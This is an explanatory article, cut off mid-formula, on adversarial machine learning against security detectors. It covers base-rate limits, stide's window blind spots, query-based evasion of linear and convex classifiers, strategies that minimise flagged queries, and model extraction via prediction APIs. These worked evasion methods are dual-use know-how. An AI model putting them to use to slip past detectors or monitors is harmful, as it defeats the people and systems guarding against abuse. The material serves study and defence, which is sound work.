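# How attackers learn and exploit the blind spots of statistical security systems

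## How a learned detector works and where its blind spots come from

Many security systems decide whether to raise an alarm by comparing each new event, person or object with statistics learned from past data. Spam filters work this way, as do many programs that watch computer networks for intruders, check faces against identity documents or separate malicious software from harmless software. Such a system is a *detector*, and anyone who tries to get something harmful past it is an *attacker*.

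Every detector misses some harmful events. A set of harmful events that a detector does not flag is a *blind spot*, and a stable one is worth finding because an attacker can use it repeatedly. Most blind spots result from ordinary decisions about what to measure, how much normal data to collect and how many false alarms the staff can handle; few are programming mistakes. The study of attacks on learned systems, called *adversarial machine learning*, has become a large field. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

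### From data to alarm

Stide, an early detector from the University of New Mexico, is simple enough to explain in full. It monitors programs on Unix computers using records of their system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, when it needs to do something such as open a file or make a network connection. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) explains that during training, stide slides a window of fixed length along records of normal operation and stores every short run of calls that appears in the window. Later it slides the same window along new records, scoring each run 0 if it exactly matches a stored one and 1 if it doesn't. It then adds up the scores over a stretch of recent windows, for instance the last 20, to measure how abnormal the program's behaviour is.

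Most learned detectors work in the same three steps. The detector first reduces raw data to *features*, which are measured properties of the data. Stide's features are short runs of system calls, while a network monitor might use bytes sent per hour. The detector then computes a *score* from the features. If the score exceeds a *threshold*, it raises an alarm, which a person usually has to review. Each step discards information. Two events with the same features get the same score, even if the events themselves are very different.

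Detectors differ in where their standard of comparison comes from. Stide does *anomaly detection*, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch one that nobody has seen before. In *signature matching*, an analyst writes down what a known attack looks like, and the system searches for it. This catches known attacks quickly but misses new ones until somebody updates the list of signatures. Axelsson cites an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

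A *trained classifier* fits a boundary between labelled examples of harmful and harmless events. It can catch variants of a known attack that don't exactly match any signature. But a harmful event unlike any of the labelled examples can fall on either side of the boundary, and the training data give no reason to expect the classifier to label it correctly. Researchers proposed combining signatures with anomaly detection as early as 1988, so that each method would catch some attacks that the other missed.

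### Rare attacks and the price of false alarms

Raising the threshold lowers the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless events that the detector flags, but it also lowers the share of harmful events that the detector catches. Lowering it raises both. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which catches every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

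How high the threshold has to go depends mainly on how rare attacks are. Write *p* for the share of events that are harmful, *d* for the share of harmful events that the detector flags and *f* for the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are real:

real share of alarms = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Axelsson introduces the formula with a medical test, and the same figures apply to security. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector flags 99% of harmful events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million events, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are therefore real, or about 1%. Perfect detection would add just one more real alarm, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 9%.

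People tend to guess far too high when they first see this problem because they overlook how common harmless events are. This mistake is the *base-rate fallacy* in Axelsson's title.

His intrusion scenario is harsher than the medical one. He imagines a small office with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily and each leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 show signs of an intrusion. If the detector caught all of them, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave only 66% of alarms real, and a rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, would leave about 2%. With a more believable detection rate of 70%, the 66% falls to 58%.

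Axelsson acknowledges that these inputs are assumptions. His view of how many false alarms the officer will tolerate is also an assumption, because no one had then run experiments on how security staff respond to them. He drew instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. The observation that staff who are used to false alarms grow lax about real ones is older than computer security, and Axelsson traces it to a 1948 source.

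When he compared published test results with his requirement, several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times the tolerable level. A few came close, including a detector built on hidden Markov models (a statistical model of sequences), but only on data that its testers had chosen. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what a detector can do. If an operator cannot hire more analysts or build a better model, the only easy remedy left is to raise the threshold, which means the detector will miss more attacks.

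### What fits under a loose threshold

Suppose a computer's daily outgoing traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the alarm goes off above 160. That threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, so ordinary traffic triggers a false alarm about once every two years. Now suppose an intruder sends some extra data every day. If the chance of an alarm on any one day is *q*, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 30 days is 1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰.

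| Extra traffic per day | Share of days flagged | Chance of an alarm within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 40 | 15.9% | 99.4% |

An extra 20 units a day is a fifth of normal traffic. The detector will almost certainly miss it on any given day, but has an even chance of catching it over a month. Doubling the extra traffic to 40 units a day far more than doubles the daily risk, because the tail of a bell curve is steep, and makes an alarm within the month nearly certain. An intruder can therefore hide a limited amount of extra traffic, but one who does not know the mean, the spread or the threshold cannot tell how much.

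An alarm level of 140 would flag the extra 20 on 15.9% of days and almost certainly within a month, but it would also produce more false alarms. Across 1,000 similar computers with no intruder on any of them, a level of 140 produces about 23 false alarms a day, compared with between one and two at a level of 160, and somebody has to investigate them all. These false alarms also make the right-hand column of the table less reassuring, because an alarm helps only if the person who receives it doesn't dismiss it as another false one.

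Some of the slack comes from judging each day on its own. Random variation partly cancels out in an average, so a 30-day mean has a standard deviation of only about 3.7 units. An alarm set at three standard deviations would trigger near 111, and an extra 20 units a day would push the mean above that about 99% of the time. Waiting for the average delays detection by a month, though, and averaging works less well on real traffic than in this example because busy days cluster and the normal level drifts.

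### Gaps that a better threshold does not close

Some harmful events score as normal because of how the detector represents them, and no choice of threshold fixes this. Stide's window length can cause this problem. Suppose a detector has learned from two normal sequences, ABC and DBE. If it checks pairs, it stores AB, BC, DB and BE. The sequence ABE never occurred in training, but both of its pairs did, so the detector accepts it. A detector that checks triples stores only ABC and DBE, so it flags ABE. Tan and Maxion call a sequence like ABE a *minimal foreign sequence*, meaning that it is absent from the normal data but every shorter piece of it is present.

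Stide's developers had found by trial and error that the window had to be at least six calls long to detect every attack in their data, but nobody knew why. To find out, Tan and Maxion examined 11 traces from the New Mexico data, all of intrusions involving a mail program. In ten of them, the shortest minimal foreign sequence was two calls long. The remaining trace had only one such sequence, and it was six calls long. The minimum of six came from this single attack, because any shorter window covered only pieces of the sequence that also occurred in normal operation.

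To test the explanation, Tan and Maxion generated a million symbols of artificial training data, planted foreign sequences of two to nine symbols in separate test data and tried every window length from 2 to 15. Stide found a planted sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. A second detector, which estimates how probable each symbol is given the ones before it, found all of them at every window length. It succeeded because the planted sequences consisted of rare pieces and its score reflected rarity. Stide doesn't record how often sequences occur, so it treats a run of calls that occurred once in training as just as normal as one that occurred a hundred thousand times.

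So part of stide's blind spot comes from a feature it does not measure. A detector cannot react to a difference that its features do not record. For example, a monitor that counts bytes per day gives the same score to a backup and to a theft of the same size.

Tan and Maxion also point out that nobody can work out the right window length from normal data alone, because foreign sequences, by definition, do not occur there. They qualify their own finding because no one had established that the six-call sequence came from the attack. It might have been harmless behaviour that was missing from the training data because the sample was too small.

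That caution leads to another source of blind spots, *sparse training data*. Tan and Maxion say that an overlong window uses more computing power but doesn't affect detection accuracy. This seems right for catching attacks but doubtful for false alarms. The New Mexico data contain up to 53 distinct calls, which allows 2,809 different pairs but about 22 billion different runs of six. The largest set of normal records for the mail program has about 1.8 million calls. Programs repeat themselves a great deal, so only a tiny fraction of the possible runs occur in practice, but a longer window still makes it more likely that some harmless run is missing from the store. An operator faced with the resulting false alarms will shorten the window or raise the threshold, and either change lets more attacks through.

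Baselines also go out of date. Suppose half the users of the computer in the traffic example leave, so that its normal traffic falls from 100 to 80 units a day while the alarm level stays at 160. An intruder who adds 40 units a day now trips the alarm on only 2.3% of days, down from 15.9%. If traffic instead grows to 120, normal use alone trips the alarm on 2.3% of days, and someone will be tempted to raise the alarm level. Frequent retraining cures both problems, but it also means that an attacker's own activity can become part of what the detector treats as normal, a danger Axelsson listed in 2000 among the standing weaknesses of anomaly detection.

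The last source of blind spots is harder to notice because the detector appears to work well. A feature can predict harm very well in the training data and still be easy for an attacker to change. For example, a spam filter may learn that a certain phrase marks junk mail, but the spammer can drop the phrase and keep the offer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers depend heavily on such features, which they called *non-robust*. In one experiment, they altered images so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet a model misclassified them. They labelled each altered image with the model's wrong answer and trained a new model on the result. Although the labels would look wrong to a person, the new model classified unaltered images well above chance, so the alterations must have carried statistical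 information about the classes.

If this account is right, a model trained only for accuracy will pick up such features because they improve its accuracy, and more data of the same kind will not remove them. Vassilev and colleagues offer the account as one possible explanation, and only for computer vision. Applying it to network traffic or payments is an inference, though the spam example suggests it is reasonable.

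### Why anomaly detection is hard to deploy

Anomaly detection was long more popular with researchers than with the people who run networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) examined why. They argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to its training examples, but an intrusion detector has to find attacks unlike them. They also gave five practical reasons. Errors do unusual harm in this field. Training data are scarce, especially on attacks. Normal network traffic varies enormously. Operators can see from an alarm that something is unusual but not what it means, a problem the paper calls the *semantic gap*. Detectors are also very difficult to evaluate soundly.

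The point about errors still holds. The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists the need for very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms as a specific challenge for anomaly detection, and adds that trying to meet all these demands at once leaves models open to attack. Modern systems can learn their features automatically, where designers once had to choose them by hand, and a stronger model in 2026 may well have a lower false alarm rate than anything Axelsson examined. But a better model doesn't make attacks less rare, and Axelsson expected the harmful share of events to fall further as faster computers logged more activity.

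Detectors also remain hard to evaluate. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA test overstated their performance, because the attacks changed between training and testing but the harmless background traffic did not. A detector with a very narrow picture of normal traffic was therefore not penalised for it. He could not check this because US export rules prevented him from getting the data. A quarter of a century later, Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Their evidence is about defences against manipulated inputs in general, and much of it comes from image recognition, so it supports Sommer and Paxson only indirectly.

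The semantic gap seems the least likely of the five to be solved by better models alone. Stide's score counts unfamiliar runs of calls. Tan and Maxion had the complete records and no time limit, yet could not tell whether the decisive run came from the intruder, and a security officer has only minutes. A more accurate model that also learns only from normal activity would flag unusual activity more reliably, but the officer would still have to find out why it was unusual.

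### Kinds of attack and what the attacker knows

The problems described so far would cause misses even if nobody were trying to avoid detection. Attackers cause more misses in several ways, which the NIST taxonomy sorts partly by when they happen. In *evasion*, which happens after training, the attacker changes a harmful event so that a fixed detector does not flag it. In *poisoning*, which happens during training, the attacker influences the data the detector learns from. A detector that keeps learning while in use remains exposed to both.

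In what NIST calls *model extraction*, an attacker submits events to the detector, records its answers and uses them to infer how the model works or to build an approximate copy, called a *surrogate model*. NIST classes this as an attack on privacy, a category that covers any leak of confidential information about a model as well as about the people in its training data. Extraction does not by itself get anything past the detector, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it is often a step toward other attacks, since an attacker with a good copy can plan an evasion in private.

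The division is older than NIST's version. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, both during training and in use, along with possible defences. They gave intrusion detection and spam filtering as examples of such systems. Two groups had already shown in 2004 that small, well-chosen changes to a message could defeat the simple linear models in spam filters.

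NIST also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to see how a detector performs against the worst possible opponent. NIST's definition includes *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker also knows about the defences. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to submit events and watch what happens. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the most practical kind because it requires only the access an ordinary user has.

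In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They may know the model's general design but not its settings, or may have data similar to the training data. For security systems, the important gray-box case is knowing the features, the measurements the model receives as input. In computer security, finance and health care, designers commonly turn raw data into a fixed set of features before any learning starts. An attacker who knows the features also knows what they leave out, even without knowing anything else about the model.

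An attacker who knows the model still has to build an attack that works. The detector operates in *feature space*, its numerical description of events, but the attacker has to act in *problem space*, where the altered program must still run and the stolen data must still arrive. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods developed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, often produce impossible results when researchers apply them to network traffic or software. A low-scoring combination of numbers may not correspond to any working attack. Many apparent blind spots are therefore useless to an attacker, and counting low-scoring points in feature space will overstate how exposed a detector is.

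An attacker without inside knowledge relies heavily on *feedback*, which is whatever they can see of the detector's reaction. A *query* is an event that someone submits to provoke a reaction. Some online services return a numerical score with every answer, and others return only a yes or no. Outside computing, the reaction may be a delay at a counter or a bag search. Many detectors give the person under scrutiny no visible sign.

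## Finding a detector's boundary by querying it

An attacker may be able to submit events to a detector and see only whether each one sets off an alarm. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analyzes how much these answers help the attacker avoid the alarm. Research published a year earlier had assumed that the attacker knew the detector perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, since most attackers must rely on prior knowledge, observation and experiment.

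### The cheapest event that raises no alarm

In their version of the problem, the attacker starts with one event that the detector flags and one that it doesn't. The attacker also has a target, which is the event they would use if there were no detector. For a spammer, this is the message that sells the product best. Every change to the target has a price, and some changes cost more than others. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, probably hurts sales more than removing most other words. If *t* is the target and *x* is an altered version of it, the total cost is

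cost(*x*) = *c*₁|*x*₁ − *t*₁| + *c*₂|*x*₂ − *t*₂| + … + *c*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *t*ₙ|

where *c*ᵢ is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit.

The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any event that the detector does not flag. An attacker rarely needs to hit this minimum exactly, so Lowd and Meek also defined an approximation factor, *k*, and accepted any unflagged event that costs at most *k* times the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and *k* is 1.2, any unflagged event that costs up to 12 qualifies. They called a type of detector learnable, in this limited sense, if an attacker can always find such an event with a number of queries that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers involved.

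An attacker can meet this standard while knowing very little about the detector. For instance, if all unflagged events were equally good for the attacker, the one they were given at the start would be a perfect answer, and they would need no queries.

### Linear detectors

Lowd and Meek focused on linear detectors, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. For example, a detector with two features, *a* and *b*, might compute the score 2*a* + *b* and raise an alarm if it exceeds 12. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold. Their target is (5, 8), which scores 18, and their unflagged example is (0, 3), which scores 3.

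The attacker first looks for one feature that affects the score, changing the flagged event's features one at a time to match the unflagged event. The alarm must stop at some point, and the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Here the first change, from (5, 8) to (0, 8), stops the alarm because the score drops to 8. The attacker now knows that the boundary lies between *a* = 0 and *a* = 5.

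They can locate it by *binary search*, which means testing the middle of the interval and keeping the half that contains the boundary.

| Value of *a* tested | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Alarm? | Boundary now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13 | Yes | 0 and 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 10.5 | No | 1.25 and 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 11.75 | No | 1.875 and 2.5 |
| 2.1875 | 12.375 | Yes | 1.875 and 2.1875 |

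Four queries shrink the interval from 5 to 0.3125, and two of the four set off the alarm. The true boundary is at *a* = 2. Ten more queries would narrow the interval to about 0.0003.

Next the attacker estimates the other weights. They move one unit of *a* back into the flagged region, from (2, 8) to (3, 8), and then lower *b* until the alarm stops, at *b* = 6. Lowering *b* by two units offsets raising *a* by one, so *a* has twice the weight of *b*. Yes-or-no answers can't reveal more about the weights than this ratio, because a detector with the score 4*a* + 2*b* and an alarm above 24 would give the same answers. The estimate also depends on how accurately the attacker has located the boundary. Starting from *a* = 1.875 instead of 2 would give a ratio of 1.75.

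The last step is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. From the target, lowering *a* by 3 or *b* by 6 reaches the boundary. If a unit of each costs the same, changing *a* costs half as much as changing *b*. If a unit of *a* costs three times as much as a unit of *b*, the total is 9 for *a* and 6 for *b*, so *b* is the better choice. Changing both never helps. For example, lowering *a* by 1.5 and *b* by 3 also reaches the boundary, but its cost is halfway between the costs of changing *a* alone and *b* alone.

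For each feature, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. Lowd and Meek used this to prove that an attacker can get as close as they like to the minimal cost of evading any linear detector with continuous features. The proof assumes that a feature can take any value. If the target were (5, 20), which scores 30, an attacker changing only *a* would have to lower it to −4. That is impossible if *a* is a count, such as the number of failed logins, so the attacker would have to change *b* as well.

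### Yes-or-no features

A spammer cannot use binary search on words, because a word is either in a message or not and has no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek found that this makes one part of the problem much harder. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is *NP-complete*. It belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

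Even an attacker who has the full list of weights can struggle to tell whether a particular word ever affects the result. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the alarm goes off above 8. The fourth word matters only in a message that contains the first two words but not the third, because that message scores exactly 8 and adding 0.5 sets off the alarm. With a threshold of 10, no combination of the three large weights comes close enough for the fourth word to matter. To tell which case applies, the attacker has to find out whether some of the large weights add up to a particular total, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra word.

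The attacker can do without the answer. If every added or removed word counts equally, Lowd and Meek's second algorithm always finds an unflagged message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the unflagged example, which differs from the target in many words, and moves back toward the target by undoing unnecessary changes and trying to replace two changes with one. It stops when neither step is possible without the message being flagged.

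The guarantee holds because if a message could evade detection with fewer than half as many changes, its changes would have to be more than twice as effective on average. At least one of them could then replace the two weakest changes in the current message, and the algorithm would have found that swap before it stopped.

Lowd and Meek tested this algorithm on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter was a naive Bayes model, which treats words as independent pieces of evidence, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which fits all the weights together. Both were linear and used almost 290,000 features. The simulated attackers knew far fewer. Some had a dictionary of 23,000 English words, while others had only 1,000 words, either the most common ones or a random selection. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and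 word list 1,000 times.

| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
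| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the typical attack needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The worst needed 50% more, while the guarantee allows up to 100% more. The results for short word lists are more worrying for defenders. An attacker who could manipulate only 1,000 random words, fewer than 1 in 250 of the filter's features, needed only slightly more changes against the maximum entropy filter than an attacker with a whole dictionary, and less than a tenth of the queries.

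These figures exclude failed runs. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker found no word that changed the outcome, because parts of the message they were not allowed to alter had already decided it. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this, but they did not test it. The thresholds were also unusually low, and each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail in the test, though inconsistent labelling inflated that number. A service that tolerated fewer false alarms would set a higher threshold, so the spammer would need fewer changes.

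Lowd and Meek described the query counts as reasonable on a conference poster, since a spammer could send test messages in parallel. They added that their algorithms were easy to analyse but did little to limit queries, and that someone who knew the field could use far fewer. Still, a test account that receives 9,000 near-identical messages is conspicuous, and the filter may change before the last one arrives. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter would still help after the filter is retrained. They also asked what an attacker could learn just by watching, in settings where test queries would be too expensive.

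### Curved boundaries

Few anomaly detectors have a straight boundary. For example, a detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal activity has a spherical one. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors for which either the flagged or the unflagged events form a *convex* region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. It showed that an attacker can evade any such detector with close to the smallest possible change to the attack, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Linear detectors are a special case, and the new method needed fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's when high precision was required.

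The simpler case is a convex flagged region. If two features are weighted equally, the events whose weighted changes from the target total *C* form a diamond around it. At each of the diamond's four corners, only one feature has changed. If the detector flags all four corners, convexity means it must flag the whole diamond, so no event with a total of *C* or less can get through. If any corner gets through, the attacker has found an unflagged event with a total of *C*.

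In the earlier example, with both prices set at 1, the corners at a cost of 2 are (3, 8), (7, 8), (5, 6) and (5, 10). Their scores run from 14 to 22, so the detector flags all four, and the minimal cost must be more than 2. At a cost of 4, the corner (1, 8) scores 10 and gets through. After two rounds of queries, the attacker knows that the minimum lies between 2 and 4 and can keep narrowing that range by binary search.

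With *D* features there are 2*D* corners, so each round takes at most 2*D* queries. If the attacker knows at the outset that the minimal cost lies between *C*⁺ and *C*⁻, and wants to end up within a factor of 1 + ε of it, the number of rounds is

*L* = log₂ [ log₂(*C*⁻/*C*⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up.

For 100 features, a starting range of 1 to 16 and a tolerance of 10%, this takes five rounds and at most 1,000 queries. The Berkeley group also proved that any method needs at least *D* queries in the worst case, which limits how far a cleverer attacker could reduce the number.

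The corner method leaves most of the boundary unexplored, which is why evading a detector can take far fewer queries than reconstructing its boundary. Mapping the entire boundary of an arbitrary convex region may take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, according to a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that Nelson and colleagues cite. Evasion requires only one unflagged event close to the intended attack. Many different detectors may still be consistent with the answers the attacker has seen, but the attacker doesn't need to tell them apart if a single event would be unflagged and nearly optimal under all of them.

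For most anomaly detectors of this kind, the *unflagged* region is the convex one, and the guarantee is much weaker. The diamond may touch the unflagged region along an edge, so checking its corners can miss the region. Nelson and colleagues dealt with this by taking random walks inside the unflagged region and repeatedly cutting away parts that could not contain an event closer to the intended attack. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, reaching the order of ten billion for 100 features. The result therefore shows that the search is possible in principle, but gives a defender little basis for judging the practical danger.

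The way the attacker measures cost matters as well. The longer version of the work, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also covers attackers who care about straight-line distance from the target rather than the sum of the individual changes. If the flagged region is convex, every method then needs, in the worst case, at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, this comes to about 10³⁷. If the attacker will accept double the minimal cost, the formula gives only about 1.3 million. An attacker who isn't fussy can therefore find an impossible search merely tedious, and a proof that optimal evasion is hard offers little protection against one who would settle for less.

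All of these results rest on assumptions that favor the attacker. The detector stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same query. The attacker knows the features and the general type of detector, and may query any combination of feature values any number of times. Nelson and colleagues made these assumptions deliberately to study the worst case, and they listed the obstacles a real attacker would face. Answers may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may know only some of the features. Most importantly, the attacker has to act in problem space, where every query must be a real object such as an email. They said it was an open question whether the search would work against a detector that learns from the queries.

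They also mentioned in a footnote that their searches are not covert. All the queries surround the event that the attacker wants to use, so anyone watching can more easily infer the attacker's intentions. They set this aside because they wanted to analyse the best possible attack, but covertness matters a great deal to a burglar or a network intruder.

### When a query is also an alarm

So far, every query has counted the same, which is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query to use an online service. In security, however, each query the detector flags is an alarm that somebody may act on. This makes the corner method less attractive, because the detector has to flag every remaining corner before the attacker can confirm that a given cost is too low. With 100 features, that can mean 200 alarms in a single round.

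Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting the two kinds of query separately:

cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged)

Here *c*₀ is the small basic cost of any query, such as bandwidth, and *c*(flagged) is the extra cost of an alarm, such as a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues then measured how existing attacks performed under this formula. The attacks, most from 2017 to 2020, alter an image slightly until a model mislabels it, using only the model's final decision. The test model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier rather than a security system, so they treated the image's original label as the "flagged" answer that the attacker had to escape. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the typical alteration down to a set size.

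| Attack | Measure of alteration | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line distance | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
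| RayS | Largest change to any pixel | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. This is expected, because an attack that explores a boundary with as few queries as possible uses queries whose results can't be predicted, and close to the boundary about half of those will be flagged.

How much an alarm hurts the attacker depends on how the people who receive it respond. As Axelsson's base-rate arithmetic showed, staff may see a hundred false alarms for every real one, so they can easily overlook a single flagged query. A run of flagged queries from one source is more suspicious. If a detector flags each harmless event independently with a 1% chance, an innocent user has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off three or more alarms in 20 attempts. An attacker running a binary search would expect to set off about ten in the same number of attempts. The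 defender can use this difference only if the system links the queries to one another, and an attacker with many accounts or accomplices will try to prevent that.

In the title, a broken egg stands for a flagged query. The image comes from an old puzzle in which someone with only one egg has to find the highest floor of a building from which they can drop it without breaking it. Binary search is too risky, because the first drop from halfway up might break the egg. The only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

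In the earlier example, the attacker starts at *a* = 0, where there is no alarm, and moves up in steps of 0.3125. The first six steps are silent and the seventh, at 2.1875, sets off the alarm. This finds the same interval as before, with seven queries and one alarm instead of four queries and two alarms. Both differences grow as the search gets finer. If the interval has 10,000 steps, binary search needs about 14 queries, roughly half of them flagged, while going step by step needs only one flagged query but up to 10,000 queries in total. An attacker who accepts two alarms can take large steps first and small ones afterwards, which reduces the total to about 200.

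Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into existing attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. A modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. A modified RayS did better, with 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries and a moderate increase in unflagged ones. But it still needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach the set size of alteration. A system that blocks users after a few dozen flagged queries would stop it, unless the attacker could keep returning under new identities.

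The modified RayS also set off 2.2 times fewer alarms than the original when tested with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of sexual images. This was one of the few tests of such attacks on a real product. Real image files store colours as whole numbers, and the search steps in most laboratory attacks are much smaller than the smallest difference between two such files. The attack therefore had to use coarser steps, which made its alterations larger and more visible. The test could not measure how much alarms hinder an attacker, because the company sells its detector to customers who are expected to submit such pictures and doesn't penalise them for it.

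### Putting a price on silence

An attack that limits only its flagged queries can become impractical because it sends too many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about ten violations. An ordinary attack, with half its queries flagged, loses its account after about 20 posts. The modified HopSkipJump may need a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. The hundred flagged queries use up ten accounts, but the million unflagged ones use up about 400, at 2,400 posts each. This assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever they reach the daily limit. They could instead wait until the next day, but sending a million posts from one account would take more than a year.

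Salmani and colleagues use the ratio between the two costs to decide where to search. Suppose a flagged query costs *r* times as much as an unflagged one. Binary search is the right choice when *r* is 1, and going step by step is right when *r* is infinite. For values in between, they divide the interval in the proportion 1 to *r*, with the shorter part on the safe side. In the two-feature example with *r* = 4, the first test would be at *a* = 1, a fifth of the way up from zero, instead of at 2.5. An alarm is less likely there, and if one occurs, it eliminates four-fifths of the interval. When they set *r* at 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

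Most image attacks use more queries to choose a direction than to search along a line, so Salmani and colleagues adapted the choice of direction too. They take samples slightly inside the unflagged region instead of right on the boundary, and give the rarer flagged answers more weight to compensate. With *r* at 100 and the total budget held constant, the two changes together more than halved the size of the alteration that HopSkipJump needed on both models in their main comparison. At ratios of 2 or 5, they describe the gains as incremental, as one would expect when the penalty for flagged queries is small.

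These experiments used image classifiers and assigned a penalty to each query, with no real accounts at stake. The attacker also has to know the penalties, which is a strong assumption for a security system because the operator decides what happens after an alarm and can change it without telling anyone. An attacker who believes the penalty for an alarm is ten times that for an ordinary query, when an alarm actually leads to an arrest, will take far too many risks.

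Outside computing, an alarm can have consequences this serious, and queries are slow. Nobody could walk through a checkpoint 9,000 times. The attacker can sometimes reduce those consequences by probing with something harmless, as a traveller does on a test flight with nothing illegal in their bag. In computing, an attacker can also use a limited number of queries to train a surrogate model, then do the rest of the search on that copy, where flagged queries alert nobody.

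## Building a copy of the detector

An attacker who builds a good copy of a detector needs the real one only at the start, to collect examples of its outputs, and at the end, to try the finished attack. In between, they can search the copy for blind spots as often as they like without being observed. They also know the copy's weights, so they can use white-box methods that they could not use on the original.

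According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, the examples can come from public data, the attacker's own legitimate queries, synthetic data or compromised logs. Stolen logs may already include the detector's answers. Published spam collections are also labeled, so an attacker who uses those labels doesn't need to query the detector. But the resulting model learns what spam looks like in general, and it will share a particular filter's blind spots only to the extent that the filter learned the same things.

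### What exact scores give away

In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran services that let customers train a model and query it over the internet. The services returned a confidence value with each label, often to many decimal places. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these values made the models easy to copy.

The simplest case is *logistic regression*, a linear detector that converts its score into a probability. With features *x*, weights *w* and a constant *β*, the confidence is

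*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *β*)))

and the attacker can undo the conversion:

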